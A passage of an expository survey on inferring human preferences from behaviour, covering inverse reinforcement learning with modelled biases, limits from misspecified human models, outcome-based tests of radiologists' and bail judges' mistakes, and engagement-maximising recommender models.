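A simplified version with invented numbers shows how discounting explains this. The nearer donut shop is four steps away, the one on her route is five, and the cafe is seven. She values a donut at 4 and the cafe at 10, and k = 1.

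| Where Alice is | Value of donut | Value of cafe |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 4/5 = 0.80 (nearer shop) | 10/8 = 1.25 |
| One step before the donut shop | 4/2 = 2.00 | 10/4 = 2.50 |
| At the donut shop's door | 4/1 = 4.00 | 10/3 = 3.33 |

Alice is "naive", meaning she doesn't foresee that she will give in. Beth has the same tastes but is "sophisticated", so she takes a nine-step detour that avoids the shop. At the start, the detour is worth 10/10 = 1, which is still more than the nearest donut.

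If Alice is naive, k is 1 and her choices contain no noise, we can infer from her route that the cafe is worth between 1.6 and 3 times as much to her as a donut. If it were worth less, she would have gone straight to the nearer donut shop, and if it were worth more, she would have resisted the donut.

Evans and colleagues consider many combinations of tastes, beliefs, discounting and noise, and calculate how probable each is given the observed route. The beliefs can be false. Beth's detour also passes a closed noodle shop, so perhaps she wanted noodles and didn't know the shop was closed. When 71 people explained one of the two routes without background information, they suggested false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation. Another 120 people, who knew that the walker was well informed and had chosen the cafe before, rated temptation the most plausible explanation.

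In the last test, a walker ended up at a donut shop twice and once took the detour to the cafe. The algorithm assigned a 59% probability to the walker preferring the cafe, and 54% of 50 human subjects also chose the cafe as the walker's preference. A noisy-rational model without temptation would infer that the walker preferred donuts.

The match with people is weaker than the paper reports. The paper gives the 54% a 95% margin of seven points, but seven points is about one standard error for 50 people. The correct margin is about 14 points, so the result is compatible with an even split. People clearly didn't just count visits, which supports the general approach. But their agreement doesn't prove the inference right, because nobody knows what an imaginary walker wants.

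### Learning the biases from data

Nobody has a complete list of human biases, and assuming the wrong one can do harm. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give the example of a student who allows two weeks for a paper, starts a month early and still misses the deadline. The student probably underestimated the work. An assistant that assumed impatience instead might conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

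"On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference" (Shah et al., 2019) tries to learn the planner with a neural network. Because of the impossibility theorem, this requires additional assumptions. The paper first assumes that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. An anti-rational planner can also be consistent, so the paper further assumes either that the person is close to optimal or that the analyst already knows what the person wanted in some of the tasks.

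The tests used simulated people with various biases moving around small grids. Half of the simulated people always took the action that seemed best to them, and the other half chose with some randomness. The scores are the share of the maximum reward that an optimal planner earned when it pursued the inferred reward, averaged here from the published results:

| Method | No random noise | Random noise | All |
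|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assuming people are optimal | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Network, assuming people are noisy-rational | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Network learns planner, some rewards known | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Network learns planner, starting near optimal | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Network learns planner, no such start | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Exact planning, assuming people are near optimal | 96% | 48% | 72% |

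Shah and colleagues conclude that the benefit of learning biases is small compared with the loss from using an approximate network. The first column supports this, but the second contradicts it, because for people who chose with some randomness, the networks that learned the planner did far better than exact planning with the wrong assumption.

The 3% row illustrates the impossibility theorem. When the simulated person was perfectly rational, this version predicted 72% of the person's moves on new grids, more than any other method, yet the reward it inferred was almost worthless. Exact planning predicted only 26% of the moves, but the reward it inferred earned 98%. Several moves are often equally good, which lowers prediction scores. Even so, an analyst who chose the method that best predicted behaviour would have picked one of the worst for inferring what the person wanted.

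### Mistakes can be informative

If an analyst knows what kind of mistakes a person makes, those mistakes can reveal more about the person's preferences than perfect behaviour would. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulate a driver merging into traffic. A far-sighted driver merges in the same way whether or not they like speed. A short-sighted driver who cares a lot about speed tries to overtake by leaving the road, which reveals their preference for speed.

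An observer who considers four preferences equally likely gives the true one a 25% probability. Watching the driver who planned seven steps ahead left that probability at about 25%, but watching one who planned only three ahead raised it to about 50%, on a geometric average.

Noise can help for a similar reason. A perfectly rational patient always chooses the drug they prefer, whether the preference is slight or strong. A noisy-rational patient might choose it 60% of the time if the preference is slight and 90% of the time if it is strong. By the formula, the strong preference is then about 5.4 times as strong as the slight one, if β is the same in both cases. Chan and colleagues prove that in some problems the reward can be completely identified from noisy-rational behaviour, while rational behaviour carries no information about it.

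In random simulated tasks, seven of the eight departures from rationality tested improved inference at some strength, although other strengths made it worse. These gains require the analyst to have the right model of the person. When the analyst treated a biased person as noisy-rational, the inference could be worse than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the initial guess. Knowing the type of bias but not its strength was often enough to do much better than assuming noisy rationality. Because the people were simulated, the experiments don't show how an analyst would discover which biases a real person has.

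### When the model of the person is slightly wrong

No model of human behaviour will be exactly right, so it matters whether small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred reward. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove that small errors in the model can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that under certain assumptions they cause only small ones.

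The negative result applies when actions vary continuously, like the dose of a drug. For any assumed model and any data set, there is a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose true reward is very far from the inferred one. The proof uses a hypothetical person whose behaviour departs from the model only at the exact actions in the data, a coincidence that is unlikely in practice.

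The good result excludes such people. It requires, roughly, that as an option's reward rises, an action that has become less likely never becomes more likely again. The formal condition is strong log-concavity, with a constant c that is larger when the data pin down the reward more sharply. The result also assumes that only one reward fits best. Then:

expected squared error in reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between true and assumed behaviour

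The divergence is Kullback–Leibler divergence. Cutting it to a quarter halves the limit on the typical error, because the formula concerns the squared error.

Hong and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the divergence that a wrong discount factor can cause, but the bound is very loose. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.95 and 0.99, the bound is 320. By comparison, a doctor who treats 99% of patients when the model predicts 1% has a divergence of only 4.5. The theorem is a reason to improve models of people, but it doesn't show how accurate they must be.

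Their experiments are more encouraging. Ten people played a game of landing a spacecraft on a pad, and the researchers tried to infer the pad's position from how the players flew. Players often crashed before moving far enough sideways. The error in the inferred position fell steadily as the researchers moved their assumed model from near-perfect flying towards the players' actual behaviour. But they built the realistic model by imitating the players, and the unknown reward was a single number.

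Skalse and Abate reach a bleaker conclusion with a different measure of error. They point out that the ordinary distance between reward functions can mislead, because R and 100R are far apart but rank all policies the same way, while a tiny R and −R are close but rank policies in opposite orders. Their measure runs from zero to one, with zero meaning the same ranking. They prove that if the analyst is even slightly wrong about the discount factor or about how actions change the state, the standard models can't guarantee an error below 0.5, at which two rewards have almost nothing in common.

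Choices alone do not reveal preferences because some large rewards cancel out. Suppose a reward function gives 990 when a patient becomes stable and deducts 1,000 one step later, when the patient leaves that state. With a discount factor of 0.99, the deduction is worth 990, so the bonus has no effect on behaviour and we can't rule it out from the record. If the true factor is 0.98, the deduction is worth only 980, which leaves a gain of 10 each time. This gain could outweigh a reward of 1 for a cure, and a larger bonus would leave a larger gain.

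The two papers are compatible because Hong and colleagues assume away the ambiguity that makes such bonuses possible, while Skalse and Abate allow every reward function and ask for a guarantee that covers them all. An analyst can exclude the bonuses by considering only a few plausible rewards, such as recovery and side effects. Skalse and Abate mention this remedy but warn that the true reward must be among those left. Limiting the rewards is also not enough by itself, since the calculation for Doctor A considered only two and could still be completely wrong because of what it assumed about A's beliefs.

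*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), an earlier paper by Skalse and Abate, proves that an error in β does no such damage because it only rescales the reward.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

In recent work, researchers mostly accept these limits and look for guarantees that hold within them. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) simplifies the calculations for a standard model in which people balance reward against randomness. It also notes that this model can fit any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability, so a good fit is no evidence that the inferred reward is the person's own.

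*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the clearest positive result. If someone acts like a noisy-rational person with a slightly different reward, the learned reward works about as well in new environments as that person's own behaviour would, apart from the usual error from limited data. The result covers people who are slightly mistaken about their goal, or more or less random than the analyst assumes. It doesn't cover people who never choose at random, and it is less reassuring about temptation or false beliefs, which may not resemble a small change in reward.

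*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2022 proof that observing people in sufficiently different environments can let an analyst transfer an inferred reward to new environments, even without identifying it fully. Such observations reduce the ambiguity about rewards, but by Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem they do not reduce the ambiguity about rationality.

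Other papers relax assumptions about the person. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops the assumption that people's habits stay fixed while an algorithm observes them. That assumption rarely holds for doctors over several years of records. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) also treats an agent's beliefs about the world as uncertain. It examines which actions remain possible under all the explanations that fit the observed behaviour, rather than settling on one explanation.

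None of these results overturns the impossibility theorem. An analyst with a sound assumption about how people choose can learn a good deal about what they want, but can't confirm that assumption from the choices alone.

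## Telling mistakes from preferences with outcomes

Outcomes let an analyst rule out some explanations of a choice. Suppose two doctors see similar patients, and one both misses more illnesses and wrongly diagnoses more healthy people. If both want to avoid errors, a difference in preferences can't explain this, so the doctor who makes more errors must be worse at telling who is ill.

### Two kinds of error

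A radiologist who checks X-rays for pneumonia can miss a patient who has it (a false negative) or diagnose one who doesn't (a false positive). The true-positive rate is the share of ill patients whom the radiologist diagnoses, and the false-positive rate is the share of healthy patients whom the radiologist diagnoses. Suppose a hospital assigns 1,000 patients at random to each of three radiologists, and 200 in each group have pneumonia:

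| Radiologist | Diagnosed | Ill patients missed | Healthy patients diagnosed | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 240 | 40 | 80 | 80% | 10% |
| B | 340 | 20 | 160 | 90% | 20% |
| C | 300 | 60 | 160 | 70% | 20% |

Each radiologist can be plotted as a point on a graph of the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate. A radiologist who starts asking for more or less evidence before making a diagnosis moves along a curve, called the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and a more skilled radiologist has a higher curve.

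A and B could be on the same curve. B misses 20 fewer ill patients than A but diagnoses 80 more healthy ones. B's choices are therefore better if a miss is more than four times as bad as a false alarm, and A's are better if it is less than that. C makes more errors of both kinds than A, so C's results are worse however bad a miss is relative to a false alarm.

Some comparisons are less clear. Suppose a fourth radiologist, D, has a true-positive rate of 85% and a false-positive rate of 20%. A could match D's false-positive rate by also diagnosing a random ninth of the patients he would normally clear, but his true-positive rate would then be 82%, still below D's. If the evidence in X-rays follows a standard bell-shaped pattern, A's curve reaches 90% at D's false-positive rate, so D is less skilled than A. If the curve has a different shape, D could be as skilled as A but more worried about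 missing a case.

### How much of the variation is skill

*Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, 2022) studies pneumonia diagnoses in the American veterans' health system, where radiologists get patients almost at random. The record shows which patients each radiologist diagnosed with pneumonia and which undiagnosed patients later turned out to have it, but not which diagnoses were wrong.

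Random assignment makes up for part of this gap. In the example, A and C have the same number of ill patients. C diagnosed 60 more people than A but missed 20 more ill ones, so C must have made 80 more false diagnoses.

If radiologists differed only in how they weigh missed cases against false diagnoses, those who diagnose pneumonia more often would miss it less often. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu found that they miss it more often. Leniency designs can therefore mislead, because they usually assume that decision-makers rank cases in the same order. For A and C, the two-judge formula gives (60 − 40)/(300 − 240) = 1/3, as if every three extra diagnoses caused one more missed case.

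To measure skill, they fitted a model in which each radiologist sees a noisy signal of the patient's condition and diagnoses pneumonia when the signal is above a threshold. Skill is the correlation between the signal and the true condition. The model also allows for patients who caught pneumonia after the X-ray. The estimates were:

| | 10th percentile | Average | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
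| Skill | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| False alarms considered as bad as one miss | 5.6 | 6.7 | 7.9 |

In simulations, giving every radiologist average skill reduced the variation in diagnosis rates by 39% and the variation in miss rates by 78%. Giving them all average preferences instead reduced the variation in diagnosis rates by 29% and had no significant effect on the variation in miss rates.

Making every radiologist use the same threshold would be a mistake. When a miss is nearly seven times as bad as a false alarm, less skilled radiologists have good reason to use a lower threshold and diagnose more people, because they are more often unsure. In the simulations, the best single threshold led to fewer false alarms but more misses, and was worse overall than current practice. Pairing radiologists and combining their readings closed 35% of the gap between current results and perfect diagnosis.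 That is an upper limit because it assumes that the two make independent errors, and colleagues in one hospital may make similar ones.

The study uses "skill" and "preferences" broadly. Skill includes effort and help from colleagues, and the more skilled radiologists tended to have more experience and to spend longer on their reports. Preferences include some mistakes, since a radiologist who overestimates her skill will choose the wrong threshold and seem to care too little about missed diagnoses. The study therefore separates how well radiologists distinguish sick patients from healthy ones and which threshold they use, but it doesn't show why they use that threshold.

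Skill can also have several parts. *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions with Variation in Payoffs and Skill* (2020) models physicians who treat urinary tract infections. Some are better at judging risk from a patient's history, and others are better at performing and interpreting quick urine tests. An algorithm trained on patients' histories could help physicians judge risk, but it can't replace a test result that nobody recorded.

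### A test for mistakes that preferences can't explain

Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, avoids assuming a particular pattern for the signals. His test asks whether any preferences within a stated class could justify a judge's decisions. The class contains judges who dislike two errors: releasing someone who then misses court, and jailing someone who would have attended. Such a judge should release a defendant if:

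risk of missing court ≤ cost of needless jailing / (cost of needless jailing + cost of a missed date)

A judge who thinks a missed court date is three times as bad as a needless jailing should release any defendant whose risk of missing court is at most 25%. This threshold may differ between judges and may depend on facts that the analyst specifies, such as the defendant's race and age. Other recorded facts, such as previous missed court dates, may affect the judge's estimate of risk but not the threshold.

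Suppose a judge sees 2,000 defendants of the same race and age group, 1,000 from the safest tenth by predicted risk and 1,000 from the riskiest:

| Predicted risk | Released | Of whom missed court | Jailed | Of whom would miss court, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safest tenth | 800 | 40 (5%) | 200 | 60 (30%) |
| Riskiest tenth | 500 | 225 (45%) | 500 | 500 (100%) |

The 60 in the first row comes from more lenient judges with similar cases. Of every 1,000 defendants in the safest tenth, these judges release 950, and 50 of those miss court. If the 50 they jail would all have missed court too, the total would be 100. Among this judge's defendants, 40 in every 1,000 are released and miss court, so at most another 60 are jailed and would have missed court if released.

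To justify releasing people who miss court 45% of the time, the judge's threshold must be at least 45%. To justify jailing people of whom at most 30% would miss court, it must be at most 30%. No threshold meets both requirements. The judge may have private information about individuals, but if that information is used correctly, the average risk of the people released must still be below the threshold and the average risk of those jailed above it. The test in general form is:

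max μ₁(x) ≤ min μ̄₀(x)

Here μ₁(x) is the share of released defendants with recorded facts x who miss court, and μ̄₀(x) is the highest possible share of jailed defendants with the same facts who would have missed court if released. The analyst compares only defendants who are alike in the facts that may affect the threshold. Rambachan proves that if the inequality holds, some preferences in the class, together with accurate beliefs and some private information, can explain the decisions.

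The test can't detect mistakes without assumptions about both preferences and missing outcomes. If every recorded fact could affect the threshold, a judge could have a different threshold for each kind of defendant. If nothing limited the missing outcomes, the judge might have jailed only people who were certain to miss court. The theorem that choices alone can't identify preferences still holds, but outcomes make it possible to test a set of assumptions about preferences and beliefs together.

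### Results for New York judges

Rambachan applied the test to the New York bail records, taking the 25 judges with the most cases, who heard 243,118 between them. He predicted each defendant's risk from the cases of other judges and sorted defendants into tenths. The numbers of judges who failed were:

| What may affect the judge's threshold | Failed | Failed after correction for multiple tests |
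|---|---|---|
| No fact about the defendant | 12 of 25 | 6 of 25 |
| Race | 12 of 25 | 6 of 25 |
| Race and age | 12 of 25 | 5 of 25 |
| Race and felony charge | 14 of 25 | 8 of 25 |

The corrected numbers are lower limits with 95% confidence. The main result, that at least 20% of the city's judges make systematic prediction mistakes, comes from the count of 5 in 25 judges, although the full sample had 265. This is strong evidence about some of the busiest judges, but the others may differ.

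In the last row, more judges failed than with race alone, even though letting the threshold depend on more facts should make decisions easier to justify. This is probably because the predictions and risk groups also changed between versions, so the comparisons were not exactly the same.

All the largest violations involved defendants in the safest or riskiest fifth. Where the data were informative, judges acted as if defendants differed less in risk than they actually did. For example, a judge might treat risks of 20% and 80% as if they were 33% and 67%. This could happen if judges pay too little attention to the recorded facts, but the test can't confirm the cause.

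Rambachan also simulated replacing the judges who failed the test with an algorithm. He scored each policy by a weighted sum of missed court dates and needless jailing, assuming the worst case consistent with the missing outcomes. An algorithm that decided only the safest and riskiest cases never did worse than the judges and did up to 20% better. One that decided every case did up to 25% worse at some weights, probably because these judges had useful private information about defendants of intermediate risk. This is a good argument for learned deferral, using the test to choose which cases to take from the judge.

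### When the outcome leaves something out

A judge could also fail the test for a good reason. Suppose she releases single parents who are likely to miss court because jailing them would harm their children. If the record doesn't mention children, her decisions look like mistakes about risk. Economists call this omitted-payoff bias, which arises when the analyst scores one outcome but the decision-maker also cares about others. Rambachan found similar results when he counted rearrests as well as missed court dates, but neither outcome measures harm to children.

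The bias can make a narrow rule look better than a wiser one. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) examines child abuse and neglect hotlines. Call workers decide which reports a social worker should investigate, and algorithms now advise them by predicting whether the child will end up in foster care. But a child can be in danger even if foster care isn't the right response, for example when treating a parent's addiction would make the home safe.

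With invented numbers, suppose an agency can investigate 100 of these 200 reports:

| Kind of report | Reports | Children placed in foster care | Children at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected violence | 100 | 40 | 45 |
| Parent with an addiction | 100 | 5 | 70 |

An algorithm that predicts foster care would choose the first group, and workers who consider all kinds of risk would choose the second. The algorithm does eight times as well on the recorded outcome, but it reaches 25 fewer children at risk. A successful visit makes the record even more misleading, because a child who was in danger and got help may never enter foster care.

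Staff may also adopt the narrower goal once they start using such a tool. De-Arteaga and colleagues warn that if a hotline mainly investigates cases that end in foster care, families may come to see the agency as an adversary.

### Learning from experts where they agree

They propose learning from experts' decisions where the experts agree and from outcomes elsewhere. A 2018 paper on selective labels suggested imitating experts where they agree so consistently that the records contain no evidence about the alternative. In their proposal, imitating experts also helps the rule account for goals that the recorded outcome omits.

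Agreement is hard to see in hotline records because only one worker decides each case, and night staff may get different calls from day staff. The method therefore estimates it indirectly:

1. Train a model to predict the workers' decisions, and find the cases where it is very confident.
2. Estimate how much each worker's past decisions influenced those predictions, using a statistical tool called an influence function.
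3. If a confident prediction depends on many workers, treat the case as one on which they agree. If it depends on one or two, it may only reflect their habits.
4. Train a final model with the experts' decision as the label where they agree and the recorded outcome as the label elsewhere.

De-Arteaga and colleagues found cases in hotline data that workers treated as high-risk but that models trained to predict foster care did not. Their method significantly improved precision, the share of flagged cases that are truly high-risk, for these cases. The result supports using experts' decisions to fill gaps in the outcome, but more precise flags don't by themselves make children safer.

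The experts may share a prejudice, just as judges who all agree may. Suppose every worker recommends investigating a certain kind of poor family regardless of danger. The method would find strong agreement and copy their recommendations, even if the recorded outcomes for those families showed little risk.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest checking whether the decisions that experts agree on fall equally on demographic groups. They acknowledge that this check isn't conclusive. A difference between groups may reflect a real difference in risk, and equal rates can hide errors that affect every group. Outcomes can't settle the question either, since the experts were consulted because the outcomes left something out. Someone who knows the field has to judge whether to trust its experts' agreement.

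The recorded outcome can also be biased. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a health programme that used predicted medical costs to decide which patients needed extra care. Care for Black patients often cost less than care for white patients with similar needs, so an algorithm that predicted costs accurately could put healthier white patients ahead of sicker Black ones.

### When the outcome is itself a choice

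Placement in foster care is at least a different event from the call worker's decision. On websites, the logged outcome is often another choice by the same person, such as clicking or watching one more video, so a system that learns from it is again inferring preferences from behaviour.

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare a website to a host who refills a bowl of crisps because guests emptied it, although some of them wish they could stop eating. In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a considered self. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user continues to the next one without thinking. Otherwise the considered self decides whether to stay. The considered self also decides whether to visit the site at all, and the model treats that self's preferences as the user's real ones.

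The model has four quantities:

- v is the average value of an item to the considered self while it is still interested.
- W is the value of spending the same time elsewhere.
- q is the probability, after each item, that the considered self is still interested.
- p is the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive self, which the paper calls "moreishness".

The considered self stays interested for an average of 1/(1 − q) items, each worth v − W. After that, impulse keeps the user on the site for an average of p/(1 − p) more items, each of which costs W in lost time. The totals are:

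session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If welfare would be negative, the user stays away and both totals are zero. With W = 1 and v = 1.6, changes in the content have these effects:

| Content | q | p | Items per visit | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 2 |
| Most moreish that users accept | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 0 |
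| Too moreish | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 4.8 |

The third and last rows both have eight items per visit, but users gain nothing in one and 4.8 in the other. A site that measures only session length can't tell the two cases apart. If it can change only p, it will keep raising p until users get no benefit from their visits, and a slight further increase makes them quit. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan prove that this happens whatever the values of q and v, as long as users would visit at p = 0. The site's only goal in their model is to make users happy, so the harm doesn't depend on a profit motive.

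Moreish content isn't always bad for users, because what tempts them may also be more enjoyable. Suppose v rises with p according to v = 1.6 + 0.8p. Welfare then rises from 3 at p = 0 to 4 at p = 0.5, before falling to zero at about p = 0.87. Session length increases throughout this range, reaching about 11.5 items at the end, so longer sessions indicate higher welfare only until p reaches 0.5, after which they indicate lower welfare.

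Better off-policy evaluation would measure a policy's effect on session length more accurately, but session length is the wrong target. The decision to visit is more informative because the considered self makes it, but it shows only that the user expects some benefit. Users visit in both the first and third rows of the table, although their welfare is 3 in one row and 0 in the other.

The model is theoretical and doesn't show how common the problem is on real sites. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan cite experiments in which people who stayed off social media seemed no less happy, and some seemed happier. That fits the model but could have other causes. Treating the considered self as the real one is also a normative assumption, and Armstrong and Mindermann show that assumptions of this kind are unavoidable. Someone who enjoys an unplanned evening of videos might reject it.

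### Outcomes that people agree on

Scoring a rule by outcomes avoids inferring preferences only if people have agreed on which outcome matters for reasons that don't depend on the recorded choices. New York law made defendants' court attendance the judges' only concern, so a court can score judges' decisions by attendance without working out what each judge wanted. A website operator who scores the site by session length has no such agreement, because the operator infers from the length of a session that the user wanted it.

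People must also agree on how to weigh one outcome against another. Radiologist C does worse than A whatever the weights, so a hospital can prefer A to C without agreeing on the weights. To choose between A and B, it has to decide whether one missed case of pneumonia is worse than four false alarms. The hospital can't determine that from the record, even if the record lists every radiologist's errors.
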